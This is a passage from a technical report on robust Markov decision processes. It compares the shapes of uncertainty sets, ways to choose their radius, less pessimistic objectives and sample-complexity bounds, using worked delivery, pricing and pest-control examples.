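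The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum, over all ways of rearranging one distribution into the other, of each amount of probability moved times the distance d(x, y) from its old state x to its new state y. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 0.1 of probability into the near hole but only 0.01 into the far one. If all distinct states are 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

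For a radius θ, the minimum is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { Σ p̂(x) · min over y of [ v(y) + λ · d(x, y) ] − λθ }

Here λ is the penalty for moving one unit of probability over one unit of distance. In the worst row, probability moves to wherever value falls fastest per unit of distance, so a moderately bad state nearby can receive more of it than a much worse one far away. There is only one unknown, but each trial value of λ requires comparing pairs of states, which takes about S² operations if done directly. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues use a one-dimensional dual of this kind in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026). In finite problems, they find the set of worst rows by solving a linear program over transport plans.

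### Outcomes the nominal model rules out

In the delivery example from the start of the report, the fast route is worth 10 if the road is clear and 0 if it is blocked, with a nominal mean of 9, and the safe route is worth 8. Suppose the firm is unsure about both routes and uses the same radius for each. Suppose also that either route could lead to the blocked state, although the nominal model gives it probability 0 on the safe route. For the Wasserstein set, let the distance between the fast route's clear and blocked states be 1, and let the safe route's end state be at distance 5 from both.

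| Set | Radius that brings the fast route to 8 | Safe route at that radius | Radius at which the safe route becomes as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, equal margin on each entry | 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Chi-square | 0.111 | 8 | 0.111 |
| KL | 0.044 | 8 | 0.044 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 7.84 | 0.119 |
| Contamination | 0.111 | 7.11 | Never, for any ρ below 1 |

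All six sets lower the fast route's value from 9 to 8 by raising the blockage probability from 0.1 to 0.2, but they differ on the safe route. Under total variation, the adversary can move 0.1 of the safe route's probability to the blocked state, which lowers its value to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Under chi-square and KL it can't, because both divergences are infinite when a row gives weight to an outcome with nominal probability 0. The Wasserstein set allows the move but limits it by distance. With a radius of 0.1 and a distance of 5, the adversary can move only 0.02, so the safe route loses 0.16.

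The last column shows how this affects the decision. With KL, any radius above 0.044 makes the safe route the robust choice. With total variation, the fast route stays ahead until the radius reaches 0.5, since the adversary can damage both routes. Contamination multiplies both values by 1 − ρ, so the ranking never changes. A firm that trusts its records of the safe route should give that route a smaller radius, which sa-rectangular sets allow.

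Ou and Bi state the general rule for φ-divergences, a family that includes total variation, chi-square and KL. Each has the form Σ p̂(s′) · φ(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. Giving any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p̂ makes the divergence infinite if φ(t)/t grows without limit as t increases, but adds only a finite amount if φ(t)/t levels off. For KL, φ(t) = t log t, so φ(t)/t = log t, which grows without limit, while for total variation φ(t)/t levels off.

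Ou and Bi also list the need for a common support, meaning the same set of possible outcomes, as a drawback of φ-divergences in general. By their own rule it applies only to some of them, and a divergence's name doesn't always show whether it does. Their table contains two chi-square distances, one dividing by the nominal probability, as above, and one dividing by the new probability. With the second version, a radius of 0.0625 lowers the fast route to 8 and the safe route to about 7.53. Reversing the KL divergence to Σ p̂ · log(p̂/p) has a similar effect, with a radius of about 0.037 lowering the fast route to 8 and the safe route to 7.71. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) assumes that every row in the set keeps to the nominal support, because an agent may never see the states it would otherwise have to learn about. This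 holds automatically for KL and for the paper's chi-square, which divides by the nominal probability, but total variation needs an extra assumption.

Restricting the set to the nominal support is risky when the nominal model comes from counts. If accidents block a road on 10% of trips, the chance that 20 recorded trips include no blockage is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The estimated probability of a blockage would then be 0, and no KL set of any size around that estimate would include a model in which blockages occur. The planner could add a small count to every outcome before estimating, or use the reversed KL divergence, which measures how much less likely the records would be under p than under p̂. Because 20 clear trips are still fairly likely on a road with occasional blockages, the reversed KL set can include models that allow them.

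Allowing every outcome can be just as misleading. With a total variation set of radius 0.1 over a whole building, the adversary can send a robot from any room to the worst spot on the map with probability 0.1 at every step. Whatever its policy, the robot would end up there within ten steps on average. The planner can rule out these jumps by applying the total variation set only to states that the robot can physically reach in one step.

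Chen and colleagues also point out that a total variation set has much the same shape wherever its centre is, whereas the shape of a chi-square set depends strongly on its centre. With a chi-square radius of 0.111, a blockage probability of 0.1 can double to 0.2, while a probability of 0.01 can more than quadruple, to 0.043, though that is an increase of only 0.033. A total variation radius of 0.1 would let either probability rise by 0.1, taking the rarer event to 0.11. An error in estimating the nominal row therefore changes the shape of the chi-square set as well as its centre, which also affects how much data a planner needs.

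### Faster updates for linked actions

With an s-rectangular set, the adversary has one budget for all the actions in a state, so sorting each row separately no longer solves the problem. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) solves it for L1 sets in two stages. For each action, a homotopy method starts at radius 0, where the worst row is the nominal one, and follows the worst row as the radius grows. This gives the lowest value the adversary can reach for every amount of budget it might allocate to that action. A bisection then searches for the value of the state. For each trial value u, it adds up the budget needed to bring every action's value down to u or below. If the total is within the adversary's budget, the state's value is at most u.

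In the depot example from the previous section, suppose the two routes share a total error of 0.2. Under total variation over all states, the fast route is worth 9 − 10x after the adversary assigns error x to it, and the safe route is worth 8 − 8y after the adversary assigns it y. Lowering both values to 7 would require 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325, which exceeds the total, while lowering both to 8 requires only 0.1. The search converges to about 7.56, where the adversary assigns 0.144 to the fast route and 0.056 to the safe one. The firm can secure this value by taking the fast route with probability 4/9, because the adversary then gains equally from assigning error to either route. If the adversary could assign 0.2 to each route, the guarantee would be 7.

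The homotopy method and the bisection run in quasi-linear time, which is proportional to the size of the problem apart from logarithmic factors. In the paper's tests, they were up to four orders of magnitude faster than a leading linear programming solver. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) extends fast updates to L2 sets, which limit the Euclidean distance between rows, and to KL sets. For L1 sets, its update ran between 10 and 430 times faster than three commercial solvers. It was also up to 30 times faster than homotopy on the largest problems, though homotopy was competitive on small ones. These tests show that computing time is rarely a reason to reject one of these shapes, but they didn't measure which shape leads to better decisions.

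### Sets built from physical parameters

An engineer may know that a robot weighs between 9 and 11 kilograms but not how far the resulting transition kernels are from the nominal one in KL divergence. It is then more natural to describe the uncertainty by a parameter, such as mass, friction or average demand. The set contains one kernel for each plausible value.

Suppose a shop's daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent arrivals, with an average of 5 customers in the nominal model that could be as low as 4. The share of days with no customers is 0.7% under the nominal model and 1.8% if the average is 4. A total variation set must have a radius of at least 0.188 to include the distribution with an average of 4, and it then also includes distributions in which 19.5% of days have no customers. The smallest KL set that includes the same distribution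 has a radius of 0.107 and allows up to 7.2% of days with no customers. Both sets therefore make the planner prepare for demand distributions that no change in the Poisson average could produce.

Ou and Bi describe two ways to define an uncertainty set through parameters. In a model by Wiesemann and coauthors, every transition probability is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, and linear or quadratic constraints bound the parameters. Convex optimisation can then solve the s-rectangular problem. Black and coauthors keep a fixed family of distributions, such as the Poisson, estimate its parameters from data and build a confidence region around the estimate. The transition probabilities are usually not linear in the parameters, so Black and coauthors replace the region with a finite list of parameter values. With an sa-rectangular set, the inner minimum is then the lowest expected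 value over the list. If the list has m entries, each update takes about m times as much computation as the ordinary update.

The worst row always belongs to the chosen family, so its form is realistic if the family is right. It can come from different ends of the range in different states, because a well-stocked shop loses most when demand is low and a poorly stocked one loses most when demand is high. The adversary may therefore choose different average demands in different states, and requiring the same average in every state brings back the linked sets of the previous section.

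A planner who is unsure which family of distributions demand follows can constrain only the mean and covariance of demand. Ou and Bi consider such moment sets reasonable for an outside quantity like demand, but advise caution in using them for transition probabilities, whose mean and variance are hard to interpret.

### Matching the shape to the error

A KL set is the best-supported choice for sampling error in a table of counts. Iyengar derives it from a statistical confidence region for the nominal row, so the data can determine its size. The derivation relies on many observations of each row, and it is weakest for rare outcomes that may be missing from the records.

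If the simulator may have left out an event, such as school traffic, the set has to include outcomes with nominal probability 0. A total variation set does this, preferably over a list of physically possible states. It is often better to add the event to the nominal model with a rough probability, because the planner can then describe where and when it occurs. A contamination set suits disruptions that could occur anywhere regardless of the action, but the planner should check whether it does more than lower the discount factor.

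Wasserstein sets suit errors that shift the outcome slightly, such as a robot stopping a few centimetres from its target or demand differing by a few units. They require a distance between states that reflects how the system fails, and this choice affects the policy as much as the radius does. In the delivery example, reducing the distance between the safe route and the blocked state from 5 to 1 would lower the safe route's value from 7.84 to 7.2. A parametric set suits a known mechanism with an unknown constant. If the assumed mechanism is wrong, the true kernel may lie outside the set for every value of the constant.

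Most of this advice comes from the mathematics of the sets and from small examples, with little experimental evidence behind it. In 2020, *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* still listed an empirical comparison of different sets on practical problems as future work. The theoretical advice is also sometimes inconsistent. Iyengar recommends against L∞ and L2 sets because they have no basis in statistical theory and are nearly impossible to size. However, Ou and Bi cite 2019 work by Russel and coauthors, who argue that the best shape depends mainly on the value function and that an L∞ set is likely to work better than an L1 set when only a few states have any value. This advice is hard to apply because a planner usually doesn't know the value function when choosing the set.

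## Choosing the size of the set, and the cost of caution

An uncertainty set of any shape needs a radius. If the radius is too small, the true kernel may be worse for the policy than any kernel in the set, and the robust value then overestimates the policy's return. If it is too large, the planner gives up reward to guard against kernels that the data make very unlikely. Practitioners usually start by picking a confidence level and making the set just large enough to contain the true kernel with that probability.

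### Radii from confidence bounds

Suppose a planner has n recorded transitions from every state-action pair and uses the observed frequencies as the nominal rows. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard radius for L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance:

√( (2/n) · log( S · A · 2^S / δ ) )

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the accepted probability that the set misses the true kernel. The L1 distance between two rows is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of next states, and S states form 2^S groups. For each group, Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on the probability that an average of n observations is far from its mean) limits the chance of an error above ε/2 in one direction to exp(−nε²/2). Summing these bounds over all groups and all S · A state-action pairs, and setting the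 total equal to δ, gives the formula.

With 10 states, 4 actions, 100 observations per state-action pair and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 13.6 and the radius is √(0.02 × 13.6) = 0.52. The dataset holds 4,000 transitions, but the adversary can still move up to 0.26 of the probability mass at every step. Reducing the radius to a tenth of its size, 0.052, takes 10,000 observations per pair, which is 100 times as much data.

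Even the smaller radius can greatly reduce the robust value. At γ = 0.99, the two-state process behind Lobel and Parr's bound has a value of 100 if it never leaves the rewarding state. Its robust value is 3.7 if the adversary can shift 0.26 of the probability out of that state at each step, and 28 if it can shift 0.026.

The radius also grows with the number of states. With 100 states and the same 100 observations per pair, it is 1.25, while the maximum distance between two rows is 2. Petrik and Russell point out that the dataset must grow roughly with the square of the number of states to keep the same confidence. They also derive a smaller radius for a planner who knows how the value function ranks the states. Only groups of the form "the k best states" then matter, so S replaces 2^S in the formula, and the radius falls to 0.42 for 10 states and 0.52 for 100. Planners seldom know the ranking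 in advance, and Petrik and Russell use the formula mainly to show how loose the general bound is.

The policy's true expected return is at least the robust value whenever the set contains the true kernel, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem state the guarantee in this form in the 2010 version of their paper on robust MDPs. The probability is over datasets, so with δ = 0.05, a planner who collected many datasets would get a valid bound from at least 95% of them. The bound holds for every policy at once, so the planner may choose the policy after looking at the data. It applies only to the expected return, and a single run can return less.

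A low robust value is also useful, because it can give an organisation a reason to collect more data or keep its existing policy instead of deploying the new one.

### Why the set need not contain the truth

Suppose the delivery firm's set for the blockage probability q runs from 0.05 to 0.25, and the true value is 0.02. The set excludes the true value, but the fast route is worth 9.8, so the firm's lower bound of 7.5 still holds. Containing the true kernel is therefore sufficient for a valid bound but not necessary.

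Let V be the robust value function of the chosen policy. Petrik and Russell show that the bound is valid if, for every state-action pair the policy uses, the set contains at least one row whose expected V is no higher than the true row's. The planner then has to bound one number per pair instead of S probabilities. If V ranged from 0 to 1 and did not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality would require lowering each expectation by 0.18 with 10 states and 0.21 with 100. The L1 sets above let the adversary lower it by up to 0.26 and 0.63, respectively.

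But V depends on the data, because the planner computes it from them. Bayesian statistics avoids this problem by conditioning on the data. V is then a fixed list of numbers, and only the kernel remains uncertain, with a posterior distribution that combines the prior and the data.

The simpler of Petrik and Russell's two Bayesian methods is still designed to produce a set that contains the true kernel. It draws many kernels from the posterior, measures the L1 distance of each drawn row from the posterior mean, and picks the smallest radius that contains a share 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws. With 40 state-action pairs and 95% confidence, that share is 99.875%. Petrik and Russell used 1,000 draws per pair, which would leave only about one draw outside the set, so a stable radius here needs many more draws.

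Their other method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), builds a set that need not contain the true transition probabilities. In an example from the paper, 10 recorded transitions lead to three next states 3, 2 and 5 times, and the prior is uniform. Suppose the third state is worth 1 and the others 0. Under the posterior, the probability of reaching the third state is above 0.29 with 90% confidence. A set containing a single row, which gives the third state probability 0.29, therefore yields a valid 90% bound, even though the true row is almost certainly different. For a value function in which the third state is the worst, this row is too optimistic and a different one is needed. To be safe for both value functions, the set has to extend from one row to the other.

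RSVF builds its sets as follows:

1. Start from a guess at the value function and find, for each state-action pair, the rows that are pessimistic enough for it.
2. Build the smallest L1 set that reaches those rows, and solve the robust MDP.
3. Stop if the set is also safe for the resulting value function. Otherwise add that function to the list and build a set that is safe for every function on it.

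The loop may never stop, in which case the planner can use the simpler Bayesian sets for the pairs that still fail the test.

Petrik and Russell first tested the methods on a problem with a single action that leads to one of five states, worth 1 to 5. They used 200 simulated datasets and a 95% confidence level, so sets of exactly the right size would give an invalid bound about 5% of the time. The Hoeffding sets and the simpler Bayesian sets never gave an invalid bound, which means they were larger than necessary. RSVF gave tighter bounds, which were invalid 5% of the time. Planning on the average model gave the tightest estimates but no meaningful protection.

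The precision did not carry over to full decision problems. In RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, the simpler Bayesian sets improved only slightly on Hoeffding's, and RSVF improved on them considerably. But none of the robust methods gave an invalid bound in 100 repetitions, nor did any in a pest-control problem with 20 population levels and 90% confidence. This is probably because RSVF still divides the permitted error δ among all the pairs and then lets the adversary use the limit in every one. In the single-action test, the true probabilities came from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so someone with a badly wrong prior has no reason to expect 5%.

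### Intervals that follow the data

A planner who can keep collecting data can revise the radius as the data come in. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) start with a very wide interval for each transition probability and compute a robust policy, which assumes the worst kernel in the set. If its guarantee is too weak, they collect more trajectories, update the intervals and recompute the policy. The user can stop at any point and deploy the current robust policy. To collect the data, they use a separate, optimistic policy, which assumes the best kernel in the set and so visits poorly known states. The method therefore requires a process in which optimistic exploration does no harm.

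Each interval comes with two strengths, n_low and n_high, which count imaginary earlier observations. After N new visits, k of which lead to a given next state, each end of that state's interval moves to

(n · old end + k) / (n + N)

The method uses n_high if the new frequencies fall inside the current intervals and n_low if they fall outside them, so surprising data move the intervals faster.

With the paper's default settings, the interval for the probability that a road is blocked starts at 0.0001 to 0.9999, with strengths 5 and 10. After 2 blockages in 20 trips it is 0.07 to 0.40, and after 10 more in the next 100 trips it is 0.09 to 0.17. If roadworks then begin and the road is blocked on 40 of the next 100 trips, the interval becomes 0.23 to 0.27, which is closer to the new rate of 0.4 but doesn't contain it.

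For changing environments, the method caps the strengths so that old data count for less. The resulting intervals adapt quickly, but they aren't confidence intervals. With caps of 10 and 20, the same history ends at 0.37 to 0.38, which is nearly right but far too narrow for 100 trips, whose sampling error alone is about 0.05. When there are only two outcomes, the rule as printed moves both ends at the faster rate and the interval keeps shrinking, so Suilen and colleagues' claim that conflicting data can widen an interval doesn't hold in that case.

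The paper's other option uses Hoeffding's inequality for each transition, which gives a margin of ±0.16 after 100 visits at a 1% error rate. To cover a whole model with, for example, 100 uncertain transitions, one would divide the error rate by 100, which widens the margin to ±0.22. The printed formula instead divides the margin by 100, which gives ±0.0016, much too narrow to support the stated guarantee.

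The adaptive intervals were the first to reach an optimal policy on all six small test problems, each repeated 100 times. On a chain of 30 states, early bad estimates misled both interval methods after about five trajectories, but they recovered within about 100. UCRL2, a standard exploration algorithm that the researchers adapted for comparison, went wrong after about 1,000 trajectories and needed about 100,000 to recover. Policies based on point estimates often performed worse than estimated, whereas the robust policies' estimates were usually true lower bounds. When the researchers swapped the chain's transition probabilities partway through learning, only the adaptive intervals led to an optimal policy both before and after the change.

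### How caution accumulates over many steps

A set that is reasonable for each state can be extreme for a whole task. Suppose a robot must complete 50 steps in a row, each of which succeeds with probability 0.99 in the nominal model. It finishes with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. If each probability may be 0.01 too high and the adversary can lower all 50 by that much, the guaranteed probability of finishing is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364. If the adversary can lower at most seven, it is 0.99⁴³ × 0.98⁷, or about 0.56.

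Seven is close to the square root of 50, the relevant scale if the errors are independent. Suppose each step's true probability is 0.98 or 1.00 with equal chance. Favourable and unfavourable errors then mostly cancel, typically leaving the equivalent of about seven errors in one direction. The robot's chance of finishing would fall below 0.52 in only about 2% of such worlds. All 50 errors would be unfavourable in about one world in 10¹⁵, yet a planner using a rectangular set optimises for that world.

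The calculation changes if the errors share a cause. If a worn motor lowers the success rate of every step by 0.01, the robot's probability of finishing really is 0.364, and a planner who allowed for only seven bad steps would overestimate it. The deviation budget from the section on linked uncertainty is therefore safe only when the planner has reason to believe that errors rarely coincide.

### Bounds and measurements of the cost

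The cost of caution can mean either the gap between the robust value and the best value achievable under the true kernel, or the reward that the robust policy actually loses under that kernel compared with the best policy. If the set contains the true kernel, the robust policy's true value is at least the robust value, so the actual loss is never larger than the gap.

Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, bound the gap for Wasserstein sets. If the set has radius θ and contains the true kernel, their bound simplifies to

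2 · L_r · θ · (1 + γ) / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γL_P) )

L_r is the most the reward can change per unit of distance between states or actions. L_P is the corresponding rate for the true distribution of the next state, and γL_P must be below 1. The bound grows in proportion to the radius and doesn't depend on the number of state dimensions. It is half as large if the nominal model is exact.

In Neufeld and Sester's example, an agent repeatedly tosses ten coins and bets a dollar on whether the next toss will show more or fewer heads than the last. The nominal model of fair coins is correct, L_r is 1, and L_P is 0 because the tosses are independent. With γ = 0.45 the gap is at most 2.64θ, so a radius of 0.1 heads costs at most 26 cents. The bound is much weaker for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 the bound would be 199θ, and if L_P were also 1, so that a difference between two states could persist, it would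 be 19,900θ.

In *A Robust Approach to Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (2008), Paschalidis and Kang computed the cost of caution in a pricing problem. A network provider can carry up to 15 calls at once and sets a fee whenever a call starts or ends. At fee u, calls arrive at a rate of λ − 5u, where the demand level λ is uncertain. Its nominal value is 60, but its true value may be anywhere between 50 and 70.

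| Range of demand in the set | Computed revenue, starting with no calls | Fee with no calls | Fee with 14 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 only | 157.28 | 6.57 | 9.43 |
| 55 to 65 | 137.07 | 6.00 | 8.57 |
| 50 to 70 | 117.48 | 5.43 | 7.71 |

Planning for the full range lowers the guaranteed revenue by 25%, and planning for half of it by 13%. Most of this drop comes from assuming lower demand rather than from the cautious policy. Low demand is the worst case whatever the number of calls, so 117.48 is the most the provider could earn if demand were 50. The paper doesn't report what the cautious fees would earn if demand were 60, but there are signs that they would lose much less than 25%. With demand at 60 and no calls on the network, fees of 5.43 and 6.57 both bring in 178.4 per unit of time, because they are equally far from 6, the fee with the highest immediate revenue. The lower fee reduces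 revenue only later, by filling the network sooner.

The same problem shows that the bound can hold even when the true demand lies outside the set. Paschalidis and Kang drew 1,000 demand levels evenly from the full range. Half of them fell outside the set's range of 55 to 65, but revenue fell short of the computed 137.07 in only 247 cases, because demand above 65 does not harm the provider. The bound therefore held about 75% of the time. By the same reasoning, a planner who wanted it to hold 95% of the time would use a range from 51 to 69. If the planner can say which kernels are plausible and how likely each is, a practical way to size a set is to draw kernels, test how often the bound holds, and adjust the radius until the rate is acceptable.

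### Less pessimistic objectives

A common objection to optimising for the worst case is that a single bad kernel, however unlikely, can determine the policy. Several other objectives take each kernel's likelihood into account. Suppose the delivery firm considers ten equally likely values of q: 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.36. The fast route is worth 10(1 − q), which ranges from 9.8 down to 6.4, while the safe route is always worth 8.

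| Rule | Fast route | Safe route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst model | 6.4 | 8 | Safe |
| Value reached in 90% of models | 7.4 | 8 | Safe |
| Value reached in 80% of models | 8.2 | 8 | Fast |
| Average over all models | 8.6 | 8 | Fast |
| Half average, half worst 20% | 7.8 | 8 | Safe |
| Three quarters average, one quarter worst 20% | 8.2 | 8 | Fast |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1.6 | 1.8 | Fast |

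The percentile objective, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010, maximises the return that a policy meets or exceeds in a chosen share of the models. It resembles the guarantee from a confidence set but doesn't need a set. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, criticise it for ignoring both the average and the tail. For example, if the fast route returned 0 in the two worst models, its 80% score would still be 8.2. Finding the best policy for this objective is NP-hard, so planners usually approximate it with a robust MDP, which brings back the oversized sets.

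**Soft-robust objectives.** Lobo and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − λ) · average return + λ · CVaR of the return

where CVaR is the average over the worst fraction of models and λ sets the degree of caution. In the table the worst fraction is 20%, and the firm switches to the safe route when λ exceeds about 0.37. The objective is equivalent to a game in which the adversary can only change the weights of the models. In the paper's pest-control experiment, with λ = 0.5 and the worst 30% of models, the adversary can at most halve a model's weight or multiply it by 2.17. No single model can take over the decision unless it already had a large weight.

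This objective is also NP-hard in general. Lobo and colleagues offer an exact method for small problems, which searches over deterministic policies, and an approximation for larger ones. The approximation replaces the average of the returns with the return under an averaged kernel, then lets the adversary reweight the models separately in every state. Averaging introduces no error if the choice of model doesn't affect how often the process visits each state, and separate reweighting introduces none if one ranking of the models from best to worst holds for every state and action. The pricing problem has such a ranking because low demand is always bad, but the crate on the ramp doesn't, because low friction helps in one place and hurts in another.

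The pest-control experiment had 51 population levels, five actions (increasingly strong pesticides) and 300 recorded transitions. The policy for the average kernel earned the most on average but had a significant chance of losing over $5,000. A robust policy based on Bayesian sets was safer, but it earned less on average and still carried some risk of very large losses. The soft-robust policies offered better combinations of average and worst-case return than earlier robust methods with shrunken sets.

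The result was less clear in a cancer-treatment simulator, where a policy decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. On the 100 models used for training, raising λ improved the worst cases and lowered the average, as intended. On 50 new models from the same posterior, the pattern didn't quite hold. A policy can evidently overfit to the bad models in its training sample.

**Averaging over models.** Setting λ to 0 leaves the average return over the models, an objective known as a multi-model MDP. It doesn't guarantee a minimum return. Optimised policies tend to fall short of their estimated returns, but Lobo and colleagues prove that averaging returns over the posterior makes the expected shortfall zero, provided the prior is right.

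Averaging returns over the plausible models can give a different value from planning on the average kernel. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a process earns 1 per step until it ends, and continues after each step with an unknown probability x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and x drawn once, the average value is 2.56, because the process lasts a long time in the few models with high x. If x were redrawn at every step, the value would be 1.82, the same as with x = 0.5 throughout. Of these two versions, only the one with redraws can be solved efficiently by dynamic programming, meaning a recursion like the Bellman equation. When the unknown kernel stays fixed, the problem is NP-hard.

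Benyamine and colleagues also show that this difficulty is widespread. Among objectives that depend only on the probability distribution of the return across models, which include percentiles and CVaR, only the worst case, the best case and the average are compatible with dynamic programming under mild conditions. A planner who wants something in between has to add information to the state, search for a policy by gradient methods, or apply a risk measure separately at each step, which changes the objective. Benyamine and colleagues list the complexity of CVaR-based models as unknown. The hardness proof by Lobo and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it relies on the special case where the objective in that paper reduces to the average.

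A policy's **regret** under a given kernel is the best value achievable under that kernel minus the policy's own value. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) proposes minimising the largest regret, known as minimax regret, as an alternative to maximising the worst-case value. In the delivery example, the largest regret is 8 − 6.4 = 1.6 for the fast route and 9.8 − 8 = 1.8 for the safe route, so the firm takes the fast route without having to say how likely each model is.

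Regret has its own drawbacks. The best achievable value depends on the whole kernel, so the planner can't work it out state by state, as it can with the robust Bellman equation. The ranking of two options can also depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose a mountain road is worth 10.2 if q is 0.36 and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 9.8, so the firm won't take it. But adding it raises the fast route's largest regret to 3.8 and the safe route's to 2.2, so the firm switches to the safe route.

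**Nested sets.** A planner may not trust any single prior but still know more than one set can express. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested sets, each with its own confidence level. The adversary picks the worst probability distribution over kernels that is consistent with all of these levels. Suppose the firm is 50% confident that q is at most 0.19 and 95% confident that it is at most 0.32, but cannot rule out any higher value. The worst distribution gives probability 0.5 to q = 0.19, 0.45 to q = 0.32 and 0.05 to q = 1. The fast route is then worth 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.45 × 6.8 = 7.1. Using only the 95% set would give 6.8, which ignores the 5% chance that q is above 0.32.

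An ordinary worst case in which q can be at most 0.289, the average of the three values, gives the same 7.1. Xu and Mannor prove that the problem can in general be reduced to a single set like this, so standard algorithms can solve it in polynomial time under mild technical conditions. They later extended the equivalence to a wide class of risk measures, but Lobo and colleagues object that this version assumes the process visits each state only once. A long-running process with a finite number of states must revisit some of them, and the single-set solution is then only an approximation.

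## How much data a robust policy needs

An uncertainty set that covers sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. If the set instead represents a difference between training and deployment, its radius stays the same however much data the planner collects. The planner still has to estimate the nominal model at the centre of the set, and any error in that estimate shifts the whole set. Sample-complexity bounds give the number of samples from the nominal environment that a planner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best.

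An upper bound on the number of samples proves that some algorithm succeeds with that many on every problem of a given size, and a lower bound proves that with fewer samples than the bound, every algorithm fails on some problem. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of getting the data. With simulator access, the planner can draw next states for any state and action at will, while with an offline dataset it has only past records. In online learning, the agent sees only the states that its own actions lead to.

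In this section, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, σ is the radius of any set of transition models, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formulas omit constant and logarithmic factors, so numbers computed from them show only how the data requirement scales.

### Simulator access and total variation sets

The standard method draws N next states for every state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as the nominal model, and applies the robust Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best possible method needs a total of about

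SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, that is a million per state-action pair.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that sa-rectangular total variation sets need

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²)

samples. Their upper and lower bounds match for almost every radius, provided ε is small enough. For radii below 1 − γ, the robust problem needs as much data as the ordinary one. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it needs only a tenth as much, or 100,000 samples per pair.

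The reason is that the adversary can always move some probability to the worst state, which pulls the values of all states together. Let M be the highest robust value of any state under some policy, and m the lowest. From every state, the adversary can send the process to the lowest-valued state with probability σ, so

M ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − σ)M + σm]

Rewards are never negative, so m ≥ γm. Subtracting m from the left side and γm from the right gives M − m ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ)(M − m), and therefore

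M − m ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − σ))

Shi and colleagues give the slightly looser bound 1/(γ · max(1 − γ, σ)). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, robust values can differ by at most 9.2 under the tighter bound and 10.1 under the looser one, whereas ordinary values can differ by 100.

If all next states have similar values, small errors in their probabilities have little effect. The main part of the final policy's error is proportional to √R/((1 − γ)√N), where R is the range of values. Setting this equal to ε gives N = R/((1 − γ)²ε²), which is the bound above with R = 1/max(1 − γ, σ).

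Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed per state-action pair doesn't grow with the number of states, S. Earlier upper bounds on the total number of samples grew with S², as did the data needed for the L1 confidence sets in the previous section. Those sets had to contain the whole true row of transition probabilities, whereas here the planner only needs an accurate worst-case expectation for the relevant value functions.

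Robust problems are easier to learn only if ε is measured in absolute terms. An error of 1 is 1% of the range in the ordinary problem but 10% in the robust one. If the allowed error is instead 10% of each problem's range, the ordinary problem needs about 10,000 samples per pair and the robust one about 100,000.

The argument also assumes that the adversary can send the system to the worst state from any other state. A planner may sensibly allow only transition models that move the system to states it can physically reach in one step. One state may then earn 1 per step forever while another, which can't be reached from the first, earns nothing, so values can again differ by 100. In that case, the proof does not show that less data is enough.

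Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper on KL sets lists an upper bound of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) for contamination sets, but a smaller one follows from an equivalence described earlier. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the discount factor γ(1 − σ). Converting an error in that problem back into robust value multiplies it by at most (1 − γ(1 − σ))/(1 − γ). The ordinary bound then gives SA/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ(1 − σ))ε²), which is close to the total variation result.

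### Why chi-square and KL sets need more

For chi-square sets, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of

SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

Their lower bound equals the ordinary requirement for radii below (1 − γ)/4. For larger radii it is

SAσ / (min(1, (1 − γ)⁴(1 + σ)⁴) · ε²)

When σ is around 1, both bounds are of order SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). For γ = 0.99, this is 100 times the ordinary requirement. At larger radii the lower bound falls before rising again, while the upper bound keeps growing. At σ = 10 the two formulas differ by a factor of about 16,000, so nobody knows how much data the problem needs at that radius. The lower bound exceeds the ordinary requirement again once σ passes about 1/(1 − γ)³. For γ = 0.99 that is a million, which is large enough for the adversary to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

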